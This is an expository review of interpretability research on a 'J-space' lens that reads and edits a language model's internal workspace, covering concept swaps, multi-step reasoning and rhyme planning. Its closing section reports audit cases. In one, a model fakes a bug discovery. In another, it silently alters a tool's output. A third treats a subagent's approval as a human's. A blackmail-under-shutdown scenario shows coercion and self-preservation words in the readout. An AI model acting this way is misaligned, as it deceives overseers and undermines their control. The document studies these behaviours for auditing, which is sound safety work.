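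When the model had to work out 3² − 2 instead, the readout at the same token showed "arithmetic" and "math" in earlier layers, then "nine", then "seven". The model wrote none of these words. Dehaene and Naccache take such results as a sign that the J-space works as an internal workspace, detached from immediate input and output.

Over many trials, the researchers counted a success whenever the target was the top token at any layer and any position in the copied text. This criterion is generous, because the target has many chances to appear in each sentence. When the model was instructed to think about the target, it appeared in a substantial fraction of trials, and usually more often in larger models. Without an instruction, the success rate was close to zero, so chance can't explain the effect. Nanda was surprised that such instructions work and has no good hypothesis for how they do.

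Lindsey had already found a similar effect without the J-lens. Lindsey told models to write a given sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about something unrelated, such as aquariums. Their activations matched the "aquariums" concept vector more closely when they were told to think about aquariums, though both instructions raised the match above baseline. This happened in every model tested. Offering the model a reward for thinking about the word had much the same effect as telling it to. But a concept vector includes both a J-space component and a remainder, so this experiment can't show which of them an instruction changes.

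Gurnee and colleagues separated the two by asking the model to imagine that a piece of JavaScript code was written in Python. They measured how active the lens vectors for Python words were. They also used a linear probe for real Python code, after removing the probe's J-space component. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 texts for each property.

The instruction typically raised the lens measure by several standard deviations but moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that actually had the property moved the probe by three to six. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" still ranked low in the readout.

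This is good evidence that the instruction didn't make the model process JavaScript as if it were Python, but weaker evidence that the instruction changed *only* the J-space. The probe learned from real examples, so it would miss a representation of imagined Python that lay outside the J-space in some other direction.

### Mentioning, ignoring and forbidding

To find out how much of the effect of a "think about" instruction comes from merely naming the concept, Gurnee and colleagues compared four kinds of prompt, each with five to eight phrasings:

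- *focus*, which told the model to concentrate on the target
- *mention*, which named the target and gave no instruction about it
- *ignore*, which called the target irrelevant to the task
- *don't think*, which forbade the model to think about it

For both categories and arithmetic, a bare mention was enough to bring the target into the readout in most trials, and an instruction to focus added only a little. Most of what looks like deliberate concentration in these two tasks could therefore be priming. (Results for a third task, counting the characters in a line, followed a different pattern and depended heavily on the wording.)

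The instruction to ignore the target provides better evidence of control. In every model, the target appeared in the readout much less often under this instruction than when the prompt merely mentioned it, although the rate didn't fall to zero. Priming can't explain the difference, because both prompts name the target. Telling the models not to think about the target left it in the readout about as often as mentioning it did. The team compares this to the "white bear" effect, in which people think of a white bear more often after someone tells them not to. The models can apparently partly suppress a concept when the prompt treats it as irrelevant, but they do this poorly when the prompt forbids it.

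A model can avoid saying a word while still representing it, and may even need that representation to avoid the word. To test this, the team adapted a method from psychology that compares how well people give a primed answer with how well they avoid it. The prompts implied a concept without naming it, for example by describing a trip with croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower to imply France. The model then had to name either the country described or a country that the sentence was not describing. The team kept 63 items on which the model did both reliably, and ablated the lens vector for the implied concept at two depths.

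Ablation in the late workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France", whether it was told to name it or avoid it. Ablation in the early workspace layers had almost no effect when the model was told to name "France", but made the model about five times as likely to say the word when told to avoid it. Weakening another concept from the same category by an equal amount had a much smaller effect, so general damage doesn't explain the result. Dehaene and Naccache compare the role of the early J-space here to that of the prefrontal cortex, which helps people and other primates hold back a habitual response.

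The same result also makes the circularity objection somewhat stronger for plain naming. To name "France", the model needed the concept's lens vector only in the late workspace layers, which are closer to the output. To avoid "France" and name another country, it needed the vector in the early layers. If the vector only promoted its own word, removing it should have made "France" easier to avoid rather than harder.

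### Questions that bring a label into the readout

A model may also need to bring something into the workspace without being told what to think about. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by putting one of two questions before the same passage. One asked for the next word, which the model can predict only if it is sensitive to some property of the text, such as its tense. The other asked the model to name that property. They then counted the positions in the passage where the property's label was in the top ten of the readout.

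One passage led up to an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model correctly continued with "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readout. When asked for the next word's part of speech, the model answered "adjective", and adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. In another passage, "past" appeared when the model was asked about the time of the events, but never while it was predicting the next word.

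Four more passages, testing dialect, register, grammatical number and tone, showed the same pattern. After a passage in British spelling, for example, the model wrote "colour" even when the dialect's name was absent or nearly absent from the readout. The model therefore used the property under both questions, but whether the property's name entered the J-space depended on the question.

The passage is identical in both conditions, so the question must cause the difference. But a question containing the words "part of speech" could prime "adjective" by association, much as mentioning oranges primes "orange". Counting wrong labels too would help rule this out. If "noun" and "verb" rose as much as "adjective", the readout would reflect only the question's topic. If "adjective" rose much more, the model must have worked out the answer from the passage.

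## Testing whether intermediate steps drive the answer

In several tests, including the swap of "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues edited an intermediate step that the model had not written out and then checked the final answer. These tests mostly avoid the circularity of the naming test because the edited word is different from the answer.

### The procedure

The test has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt whose answer depends on a known intermediate that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.
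2. Apply the lens and confirm that the intermediate appears in the readout at the middle layers.
3. Pick an alternative from the same category and swap the two lens vectors' coordinates at every token position.
4. Check whether the model's top answer is now the one the alternative implies.

The last step is a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes. Almost any large enough edit can stop a model from answering 8, but only a model that goes on to look up how many legs an ant has should answer 6.

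The first step is easy to get wrong, because a model may reach the answer from the clue without using the intermediate. *JLence*, a hobbyist reproduction of the J-lens experiments on small open models, uses a prompt that asks for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. In Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 42 layers, the J-lens ranks "Paris" first by layer 25, with "France" close behind it from there to layer 40. This doesn't establish that the model reasoned in two steps, because the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the model could have gone straight from the tower to the city. Asking for the country's currency would make that shortcut useless.

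A swap can expose a shortcut the researcher overlooked. If a model had learned to associate webs directly with the number eight, it would still answer 8 after the edit.

### Three worked examples

For the spider prompt, the readout shows "spider" at the relevant positions in the middle layers. Swapping it for "ant" leaves the clue about webs in place, which still points to a spider. The edited model answers 6, so the later layers took the animal from the edited representation instead of working it out again from the clue.

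The second prompt was a request, in Chinese, for the opposite of 小 ("small"). Sonnet 4.5 answered 大 ("big"), and the readout at the middle layers contained the English words "big" and "bigger" as well as the Chinese answer. When the researchers swapped "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer", the model answered 长 ("long"). Since "long" isn't the opposite of "small", the model evidently translated the swapped-in concept into Chinese without working out the opposite again.

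This is weaker evidence than the spider result, because "long" and 长 mean the same thing. If their lens vectors overlap, the edit may have promoted the Chinese word directly. The readout also contains "Chinese", which suggests that the model represents the concept and the output language separately. One way to test this is to swap "Chinese" for "French" and check whether the model answers "grand".

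The third prompt contains a history of the model's choices between A and B, ending in A, and a statement that the latest outcome made the model either happy or sad. The model has to consider whether to repeat or switch its choice, then answer with one letter. At the full stop that ends the prompt, the readout shows "repeat" and "continuation" in the happy version, and "switch" and "change" in the sad one. Both versions mention both strategies, so the readout isn't just copying words from the prompt. When the researchers swapped the strategy vectors between the two versions, the model's choice changed from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one.

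Overlapping vectors are a poor explanation for this result, because "switch" implies the letter B only when the last choice was A. A history ending in B would be an even better test, because the same edits should then produce the opposite letters.

### How often the swap works

The team ran the swap on 50 two-hop prompts, choosing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. The answer implied by the replacement ranked first in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, a larger Anthropic model.

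All 50 intermediates have single-token names, so the lens's difficulty with longer names can't explain the failures. That difficulty appeared in a separate test of 112 pairs, where J-lens swaps worked much less often when the names took several tokens, while template-lens swaps worked about as well as with single-token names. The failures here may occur because some lens vectors are slightly wrong, the swap is too weak, or the model has a second route to the answer that the edit leaves intact. So 70% is not an estimate of how often the model uses the intermediate.

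### Does "spider" already contain "eight"?

The success rate could also be too high if the lens vector for "spider" includes a little of "eight". Suppose each unit of the "spider" vector contains 0.2 units of "eight", and each unit of the "ant" vector contains 0.2 units of "six". Replacing three units of "spider" with three of "ant" would then remove 0.6 units of "eight" and add 0.6 units of "six", which could change the answer without the model looking anything up.

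Swapping an intermediate, such as "spider" for "ant", might change the answer from "8" to "6" only because the edit also brings in some "six". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues compared intermediate swaps with direct swaps of the answers over different ranges of layers. If this explanation were right, both swaps should take effect at the same depth. In the successful trials on Sonnet 4.5, the intermediate swap took effect earlier than the answer swap, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth.

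A real two-step computation would produce such a gap. The model has to identify the animal before it can retrieve the number of legs, so an edit to "spider" works only before the retrieval. An edit to "8" made before the retrieval may have no effect, because later layers can still compute the original answer from the unedited "spider".

The gap in depth is also evidence against the possibility that the model finds the parts of the answer in parallel. For a question about the currency of the country where sushi comes from, the vector for "yen" might be roughly the sum of a general direction for Japan and a general direction for currencies. The model could then find both directions at once and add them, without identifying the country before the currency. Swapping the country would still produce the right new currency, but it should work at about the same depth as swapping the currency itself.

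The 17% figure is a median over successful trials, so some prompts may show little or no gap. Overlap between the vectors could also make a real effect look larger.

### The J-space component against the remainder

These swaps show that changing the J-space can redirect an answer, but changing the rest of the activation might work equally well. To compare the two, the team needed to derive vectors for the intermediates without using the lens. For each of 90 two-hop prompts, they collected other prompts with different clues to the same intermediate and different questions about it. For China, for example, one prompt might combine a clue about pandas with a question about the language, while another might combine a clue about the Great Wall with a question about the currency. They averaged the activations on these prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. Varying the clues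 and questions helps average out everything except the concept the prompts share.

The researchers then split each vector with k = 25. The J-space component typically explained 10–15% of its variance. Swapping different parts of the vectors gave these results:

| Vectors used for the swap | New intermediate's answer becomes the model's first choice |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space components | 61% |
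| Remainders | 28% |
| Remainders, with the concept's J-space coordinates clamped | 6% |

The circularity that complicated the naming test matters less here, because the definition of the lens vectors doesn't imply that removing a vector's J-space component should remove the vector's influence on an answer about currencies.

The remainder succeeded on 28% of the 90 prompts (95% confidence interval about 20% to 38%), compared with only 5% of trials in the naming test, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The clamp removes most of it. The team concludes that the remainder works mainly through the J-space, presumably because later layers detect the new concept in the remainder and write it into the J-space.

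But besides blocking this route, the clamp keeps the original concept in the J-space at its usual strength, so the model has one country in the remainder and another in the J-space. The 6% result shows that the model usually follows the J-space when the two conflict. When they agree, the model may still need details from the remainder, such as facts about China that later layers use once the J-space has identified the country. To test this, a researcher could delete the concept from the remainder, leave the J-space component unchanged, and check whether the model can still name the currency.

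### Three steps of arithmetic

Arithmetic is useful for checking the order of the steps because each result depends on the one before. Opus 4.5 correctly answers the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires 4 + 17 = 21, then 21 × 2 = 42, then 42 + 7 = 49.

At the last token of the prompt, none of the three results appears in the readout for roughly the first third of the model. They then rise through the ranking together. During this rise, the lens may be picking up only that a number is coming, so a fairly high rank for 42 doesn't mean the model has calculated it. The three separate at about 71% of the depth, where 21 reaches first place. The next to reach it is 42, about eight percentage points later, followed by 49 in the last few layers. The team sampled 25 layers, about four percentage points apart, so the gap between 21 and 42 is only two readings.

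The researchers also checked this order without the lens. To replace 21 with another value, they averaged the activations over many prompts where the first sum had the new value, subtracted the average over many prompts where it was 21, and added the difference to the activation at a single layer. This changed the model's answer to the one that follows from the new value at about 71% of the depth, but not at earlier or later layers. The same kind of edit worked for 42 at about 79%, and for 49 only near the end. Both methods therefore place the steps at the same depths, even though they compute their vectors differently.

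On Sonnet 4.5, the team used coordinate swaps to test what the model does with each result:

| Swap | Calculation it implies | New top answer |
|---|---|---|
| 42 for 63 | 63 + 7 | 70 |
| 21 for 63 | 63 × 2 + 7 | 133 |
| "doubled" for "tripled" | 21 × 3 + 7 | 70 |

The first two swaps both insert 63, but the model gives different answers. This is strong evidence that the swaps don't work by inserting the answer along with 63. Any overlap between the vector for 63 and the vectors for 70 or 133 wouldn't explain why each answer appears only in the right case.

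The third swap changes an operation. The word "doubled" isn't in the prompt. When the team traced the calculation with an attribution graph built from lens vectors, the number 2 never appeared as a separate item. The model seems to combine the multiplication sign and the 2 into a single instruction to double.

Some steps don't depend on the J-space in this way. Swapping the 4 or the 17 for another number had almost no effect on the answer. The researchers infer that the model does the first addition outside the J-space and then writes the result into it. Swapping the 7 made the answer implied by the new number more likely, but 49 remained the most likely answer. They suggest that the model may have partly combined "+ 7" into an instruction too, one that no single token in the vocabulary can express.

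### One concept under many questions

Each swap so far has tested whether a concept feeds one computation. To test whether different computations can use the same concept, Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap in prompts that asked different questions about one thing. Unlike the earlier prompts, these name the concept openly, as in "the capital of France is". When they swapped "France" for "China" inside Sonnet 4.5, the model gave China's capital, language and continent.

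The full test has four categories, each with four items and four questions. The four items in a category make 12 ordered pairs, so there are 4 × 4 × 12 = 192 trials. The basic swap succeeded in 76 of them, and doubling its strength raised that to 101. *J-Space* takes these totals as meaningful evidence that the model reuses a concept for different answers, but not that the concept fully controls those answers.

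The total combines categories with very different success rates. At normal strength, swaps between countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials, while swaps between number words never succeeded. The other 34 successes came from months and animals, and swaps between months succeeded more often than swaps between animals.

The country results are good evidence of flexible use. For at least six of the 12 country pairs, the same swap gave the right new answer to all four questions, because the six failures can affect at most six pairs.

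### Why swaps fail

When a swap failed, the model usually still gave the right answer for the original item, and the target's answer often appeared lower in its list of likely answers. Doubling the strength of the edit turned some failures into successes, so many of the failed edits probably moved the activation in the right direction but not far enough.

The team measured how strongly the source concept was present before the edit using workspace loading, which is the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's lens vector. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. They averaged the loading over two positions, where the item appears and where the model answers. Countries had the highest loading and number words the lowest, and loading predicted the edit's success well.

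Part of this relationship follows from the swap itself. If an activation contains an amount c_s of the source vector v_s and c_t of the target vector v_t, the swap changes it by

(c_s − c_t)(v_t − v_s)

When c_t is zero, a source with a strength of 2 produces an edit ten times as large as a source with a strength of 0.2. A weakly present concept therefore gets a small edit, and if that edit fails, it is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept. Making every edit the same size would allow a fairer comparison. If edits to number words still failed when they were as large as the edits to countries, their size couldn't explain the failure.

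Gurnee and colleagues suggest two explanations for the number-word results. The model may handle small numbers outside the workspace, or the lens may have the wrong directions for them. The arithmetic results bear on both. Swaps of 21 and 42 worked, so the model can hold some numbers in a form that the lens can detect. Swaps of 4 and 17 didn't work, and the model read these small numbers from the prompt, much like the number words. Perhaps calculated results enter the J-space while simple inputs often stay out of it. That would favour the first explanation, but the evidence comes from numerals in a single calculation.

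A better test would derive a vector for "three" by averaging activations, as the team did for 21, and swap it in on each of the four number questions. If one vector changed all four answers, the model would have a shared representation of "three" that the lens had missed. If each question needed its own vector, separate circuits would be the better explanation.

### How specific is the swap?

A swap that changes every answer about France may have replaced something broader than France. *JLence* checked for this by making the same France-to-China swap in a prompt about Germany, where a swap specific to France should have no effect. In Qwen2.5-7B, the swap changed the answers about France to the corresponding ones for China, but the probability of "Beijing" as Germany's capital stayed at around 0.5%.

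The check failed on two other models. In Gemma 2 9B, the edit changed the answers for France's capital, language, continent and currency to China's, but it also changed the answer for Germany's capital from "Berlin" (58% probability) to "Beijing" (72%). In the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of "Berlin" fell from 48% to 0.8%. The project's author concludes that the edit in Gemma really replaces "European country" with "China".

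These results come from a few prompts in an unreviewed project and may not hold for much larger models. But they show a gap in the evidence for flexible use, because four matching answers can come from a vector that doesn't distinguish France from its neighbours. Gemma may answer all the questions using a shared but coarse representation of a European country, and keep the details that separate France from Germany somewhere else.

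## Testing whether the model holds a plan for later words

In most of the swaps so far, the intermediate step led to an answer the model was about to give. In a couplet, the rhyme comes at the end of a line the model hasn't started yet. The model may choose the rhyming word first and write the line towards it, or it may start the line without a rhyme in mind and pick one when it reaches the end.

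### What counts as a plan

A plan, in the strict sense, is a representation of a later output that changes the words the model writes before that output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) divides this definition into two conditions. In forward planning, a representation in a text of length n causes the model to produce a particular word or concept at position n + k, where k > 1. In backward planning, the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept.

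"The capital of Texas is Austin" can meet the first condition without meeting the second. A model may already represent "Austin" at the token "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would write "is" after "Texas" whatever the capital was, so the early representation of "Austin" hasn't influenced the word in between. By contrast, a model continuing "Someone who handles financial records is" needs some representation of "accountant" to write "an" rather than "a" next.

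A model can also carry useful information forward without having chosen a later word. After reading a line that ends in "night", it represents the word's sound, which will help it rhyme the next line. If it writes that line without regard to the rhyme, then attends to "night" only at the last position and picks a word that rhymes, it is improvising. Improvised lines can rhyme too, so the poem alone doesn't show whether the model planned the rhyme.

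### Preparing for later tokens

Early research tested whether activations contain information about tokens further ahead. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict the later output of GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, from the activation at a single token, and at some layers they were right more than 48% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen object that this kind of success doesn't establish planning, because a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no plan.

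Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?*, set out two explanations for why activations predict later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something that doesn't help with the next token but will help with a later one. In the breadcrumbs explanation, the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and this happens to be useful later too. Ordinary training encourages both, because attention lets later positions use what earlier ones computed:

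training signal at a position = effect on the prediction made there + effect on later predictions

Pre-caching is when a model computes information at one word that doesn't help predict the next word but does help predict later ones. "Myopic" training removes the part of the training signal that rewards this. If a normally trained model predicts much better than a myopic one, pre-caching is a likely reason. Wu and colleagues found little pre-caching in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, but more in larger models.

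*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) also supports the breadcrumbs explanation, in which features that help predict the next token also happen to help with later ones. The paper describes a linear map trained to predict several tokens ahead from the residual stream of Gemma 2. Pre-cached features, which the model computes for use at later tokens, contributed less to these predictions than features that directly served the next token. The paper takes this as strong evidence that looking ahead doesn't come from implicit planning.

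That conclusion is too broad if planning has the strict meaning above. Pre-caching covers information that doesn't help with the next token, but a plan has to influence the words before its goal. The representation of "accountant" helps the model choose "an" and then "accountant", so it would count as a breadcrumb even though it is also a plan. The result also averages over ordinary text, where there may be little to plan.

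Rhyming couplets are a better place to look for a plan for later words than ordinary text. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on ordinary text to predict the token eight places ahead, and these did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In couplets, the rhyme also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but a probe at the line break predicted it far more accurately.

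### Planned rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the team traced "rabbit" back through the graph, they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

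They then edited those features. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the edit changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. In another test, they suppressed both "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green", taken from a different poem, at one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they made this edit at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a planned-word feature made the model end the line with that word 70% of the time.

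"Green" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the edit did more than strengthen a word the rhyme already favoured. But the 70% measures only the last word, and the evidence that whole lines adapt comes from a smaller set of examples. The team also found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, and couldn't tell whether the model had no plan in the other half or had one that their feature dictionary missed. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, adds that the team gave no numerical strength for the edits, which makes the experiment harder to repeat.

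### The soldier couplet

Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test with the J-lens. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the readout already included "fight" at the start of that second line. When they swapped the lens vectors for "fight" and "light", the line ended in "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the change began one word before the rhyme.

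A claim of planning needs four checks:

1. **Timing.** Edit the representation only before the line begins and leave every later position alone.
2. **Intervening words.** Compare the words before the goal with and without the edit.
3. **An alternative plan.** Put in a different goal and see whether the model reaches it with a line that makes sense.
4. **Association.** Make an equally large edit along an unrelated direction, and make the original edit in a text where no rhyme is due.

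The soldier couplet does well on the second and third. "Morning" suits "light" better than "coming" does, and the new line still rhymes with "night". It is weaker on timing, because the researchers made the swap at every token position, including those in the second line. The readout shows that "fight" was present early, but the edit can't show that the early copy was the one that affected the wording. The model may have settled on "light" only when it was about to write "morning".

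Word association could also explain the result. A soldier makes "fight" likely without any rhyme, and "morning" and "light" often occur together. If the same swap in a prose sentence about a soldier also made "morning" more likely, the couplet would be weak evidence of planning. The couplet is a single example, so it is best treated as a sign that the J-lens can show a planned word. The Haiku experiments are stronger evidence that such plans exist.

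### Where open models keep the rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, looked for planning in 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They collected first lines for ten families of rhymes, such as words ending in "-ight", and made a steering vector for each pair of families from the difference between their average activations. They added this vector at one token, either the last word of the first line or the line break after it, and let the model write the second line. Ma and Rui used activation patching instead. They copied an activation from a couplet with one rhyme into a couplet with another, one layer at a time, in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Together the two studies show that the effective position depends on the model:

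| Model | Edit at the first line's last word | Edit at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | Changes the rhyme | Changes the rhyme |
| Gemma 3 27B | Changes the rhyme in early layers, with a sharp drop around layer 30 | Changes the rhyme, in up to 63% of samples at layer 33 |
| Qwen3 32B | Changes the rhyme | Almost no effect |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Changes the rhyme | Almost no effect |

In all three large models that Ma and Rui tested, a probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break. Only Gemma 3 27B used that information there. In that model, five attention heads copy the rhyme from the last word to the line break, and they account for about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole activation. The 63% figure comes from five pairs of prompts, with a 95% confidence interval of 48% to 78%. However, Maar and colleagues used another method and found the same difference between models.

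An edit at the last word of the first line can change the rhyme even if the model doesn't plan. The edit changes the information stored about a word the model has already read, and an improvising model would use that information when it chose the rhyme. The same is true of an edit at the line break if the five heads carry only a sound there. In either case, the edit is evidence of planning only if it also changes the words leading up to the rhyme.

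### Whether the line prepares for its ending

Maar and colleagues tested this by taking a line the model had written, such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleting its last word and the line it rhymed with, and asking the model to fill the gap. Nothing left in the prompt indicated the rhyme. If the model still chose words in "-ick" more often than it did for lines written to other rhymes, the line itself must have favoured that ending. Every model did better than chance.

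Topic could explain part of this. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, the second line will probably stay on that subject, and "light" fits the subject whether or not it rhymes. The steering results help separate rhyme from topic, because the first line stays the same and only the vector changes. Steered lines led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. In one case, steering changed Gemma 2 9B's line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The vector might still carry some of the usual topics of "-ight" lines, since the researchers made it from such lines. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion parameters.

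Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion about couplets in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. When they strengthened features for a new rhyme sound at the end of the first line, the larger models produced that rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60%. The earlier words in the second line changed too. To test whether these changes helped set up the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model complete them with the steering still on. The model produced the new rhyme equally often after either line, so the changed words did not prepare for it any better than the original ones.

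The two tests may disagree because steering pushes the model strongly towards the new rhyme whichever line it is completing, which could hide a modest difference between the lines. Maar and colleagues removed both the steering and the first line, so only the remaining wording could favour a rhyme. Their test is more sensitive, but a small preference in the wording is weaker evidence of planning than a line built around a chosen word.

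The circuits Hanna and Ameisen traced look much like improvisation. The rhyme has little influence on how Qwen3 14B starts the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the position become active and direct attention back to the first line, which retrieves the rhyme sound. In a minority of couplets, the model represents a particular word slightly ahead of time, such as "night" before it writes "in the night". When the team added features for particular words to children's stories, the larger models more often wrote whole phrases that led up to the word.

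Planning was clearer over one or two words. Qwen3 14B usually chose "an" correctly in sentences like the one about financial records, while the two smallest models always wrote "a". Removing the features for the coming noun made the larger model worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five helped models that had failed. Most of that benefit disappeared when the "accountant" features were strengthened with all other features held fixed. The noun features must therefore influence the article mainly through later features, including some that stand for "say a or an", rather than by promoting "an" directly.

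### Small models that improvise

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Gemma 2 2B, which finished it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They searched for features that pointed to a later word. Suppressing such a feature also had to change the next token, change something between that token and the later word, and remove the later word. No feature met all these criteria for "habit". The features that promoted "habit" had an effect only at the last position, where cues about sound combined with cues about compulsion from "had to grab".

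The same model gave mixed results on 60 short programming tasks. In one task, it had to form the largest number from a list of digits. A feature for "sort" was active just before the model wrote `digits`, and suppressing that feature made the model begin with `max_num =` instead and fail the tests. This looks like a short plan, since `digits` is the right way to start if the next step is to sort the list.

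Two of their other cases are less convincing. The pipeline traced a planned "1" and a planned "2" back to features in the first layer, and the "2" to the word "find" in the task description. A model has done very little computation by that layer, so it is very unlikely to have chosen a formula. Suppressing those features may have changed how the model read the task. The method also only removes goals, so its results can't show whether the model lost a plan or fell back on simpler code because it was damaged. Adding a different goal would help distinguish these explanations.

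Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin added a word's features at the line break, the edit worked only on the next token. In Gemma 2 2B, the added word opened the new line in 703 of 720 samples, and the end rhyme did not change. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "Around" is the added word.

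Counting rhymes alone can mislead. A line that both opens and ends with "around" would count as a success for the new rhyme, although repetition is a simpler explanation. After Jacopin removed such lines, the apparent gain in Gemma 2 2B vanished. Random features, used as another control, also had most of their effect at the last token of the prompt, so an edit may work best there only because that position is closest to the output. But the rhyme features had much larger effects, raising a word's probability to 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 85% in Llama 3.2 1B, while no random feature raised its own word above 0.3%.

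These edits depended on finding the right features, so Jacopin also patched whole activations. Each test used two poems whose text up to the line break differed only in the last word. Copying the line-break activation from one poem to the other at every layer changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. The experiment could have detected a change in 1.4% of lines. The copied activations differed between the poems, so the line break contained information about the previous word that the model didn't use for the rhyme.

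The patching result covers only Gemma 2 2B, which rhymed in 20% to 42% of lines on these prompts. It is good evidence that this model doesn't plan its rhyme at the line break, but the model could still choose one partway through the line. Jacopin treats the result as a limit on where the Haiku finding applies. Scale is probably one reason for the difference, but it can't be the only one, because Llama 3.1 70B doesn't use the line break either.

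### From one word to several steps

A rhyme is an easy goal to plan for because it is a single target at a predictable place, and many different lines can lead to it. A plan with several steps also needs an order, and some steps will depend on the results of others. The three-step sum from the previous section had an order, but the model worked through it on the way to a single output. The choice between repeating and switching was a one-step strategy.

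Some evidence suggests that models look further ahead when a task requires it. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) measured how much information about later tokens is present in a model's computation before it writes anything. This information mostly concerned the next few tokens in models trained on an artificial grammar, but it stayed comparatively high for tokens further along in models trained to find paths. Path-finding is closer to the case of interest because a path has several steps, but the measurement can't show whether the model uses the information to choose its first move.

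Success at one kind of planning also doesn't imply a general ability to plan. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry the planned rhyme to later words, but those heads do little when the model plans the noun in an answer. Hanna and Ameisen think models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common tasks such as choosing "a" or "an". Separate circuits could still read their goals from a shared workspace, but none of these experiments tests that.

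A researcher could test for a plan with several steps by editing one step and leaving the others alone. Suppose a model is about to write a program that removes duplicates from a list, sorts it and returns the first item. Before it starts, the researcher replaces "sort" with "reverse". If the model holds a plan, it should still remove the duplicates, then reverse the list. Switching the order of two steps would be harder, because a readout that contains both "sort" and "duplicates" doesn't show which comes first.

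Hanna and Ameisen suggest that the way models are trained may limit their planning. During pretraining, a model that fails to prepare for "accountant" still gets the correct "an" from the training text and can continue from there. In reinforcement learning on its own output, the model has to continue from whatever it wrote, so poor preparation does more harm. Running the same planning tests on a model before and after reinforcement learning would show whether this difference affects planning.

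## Using the readout in safety audits and in training

A model can recognise a test or consider a harmful plan without writing about either. An auditor who reads only the output may then give the model credit for behaviour that depended on recognising the test. Reading a transcript with the J-lens takes so little compute that auditors could do it for large numbers of transcripts. Gurnee and colleagues tried it on transcripts from Anthropic's safety tests of its own models.

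### The order of an audit

An audit with the J-lens has four steps:

1. Choose the positions where the model makes decisions, such as the last token before its reply, the start of a tool call, or the point where it changes its plan.
2. Read the workspace layers at those positions. In Sonnet 4.5 these run from about 38% to 92% of the depth.
3. Read the same positions in a baseline, which can be a version of the model without the suspected problem, or the same model on a harmless version of the prompt.
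4. Remove or swap the lens vectors for anything that looks important, and check whether the behaviour changes.

The choice of position matters because revealing words may appear in the readout only briefly. In one transcript, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the readout at the comma where the model changed course. "Fake" appeared at the verb "add", before the model had written any word about deception.

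A second transcript shows why the audit needs a baseline. A tool returned a wrong value, and Opus 4.6 replaced it with the right one without saying so. "Hiding" appeared in the readout at the start of the tool call, before the wrong value arrived. The team traces the word to the system prompt, which described tool calls as private, though it could look like an intention to conceal. "Secret" appeared just after the wrong value arrived. Running the same prompt with a working tool would show how much the system prompt accounts for these words.

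In a third case, the model had a subagent approve an action, then treated the approval as if a human had given it. The readout contained "fake" and "fraud" while the model wrote the message, and "unsafe" while it acted. A month before the J-lens paper, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Mythos 5 that interpretability analyses indicate Mythos 5 is aware, while taking some of its reckless or destructive actions, that they are transgressive. An auditor has to edit an assessment such as "unsafe" to find out whether it affects what the model does.

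### The blackmail scenario

The team carried out such an edit on a scenario from earlier research. The model plays an assistant with access to a company's email. It discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day.

The researchers read Sonnet 4.5's activations before it began its reply. While it was reading about the affair, the readout included "leverage", "scandal" and "black", which they take as the start of "blackmail". When it reached the shutdown announcement, the readout included "threat", "survival" and "preservation". At the last position before the reply, it included "leverage", "threatening", "murder" and "solution". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 unedited runs. These words show that it represented coercion as a possibility, as any attentive reader of those emails might, but they are poor evidence that it intended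 coercion. Giving the same emails to a model that isn't due to be shut down would show how much of the readout comes from ordinary comprehension.

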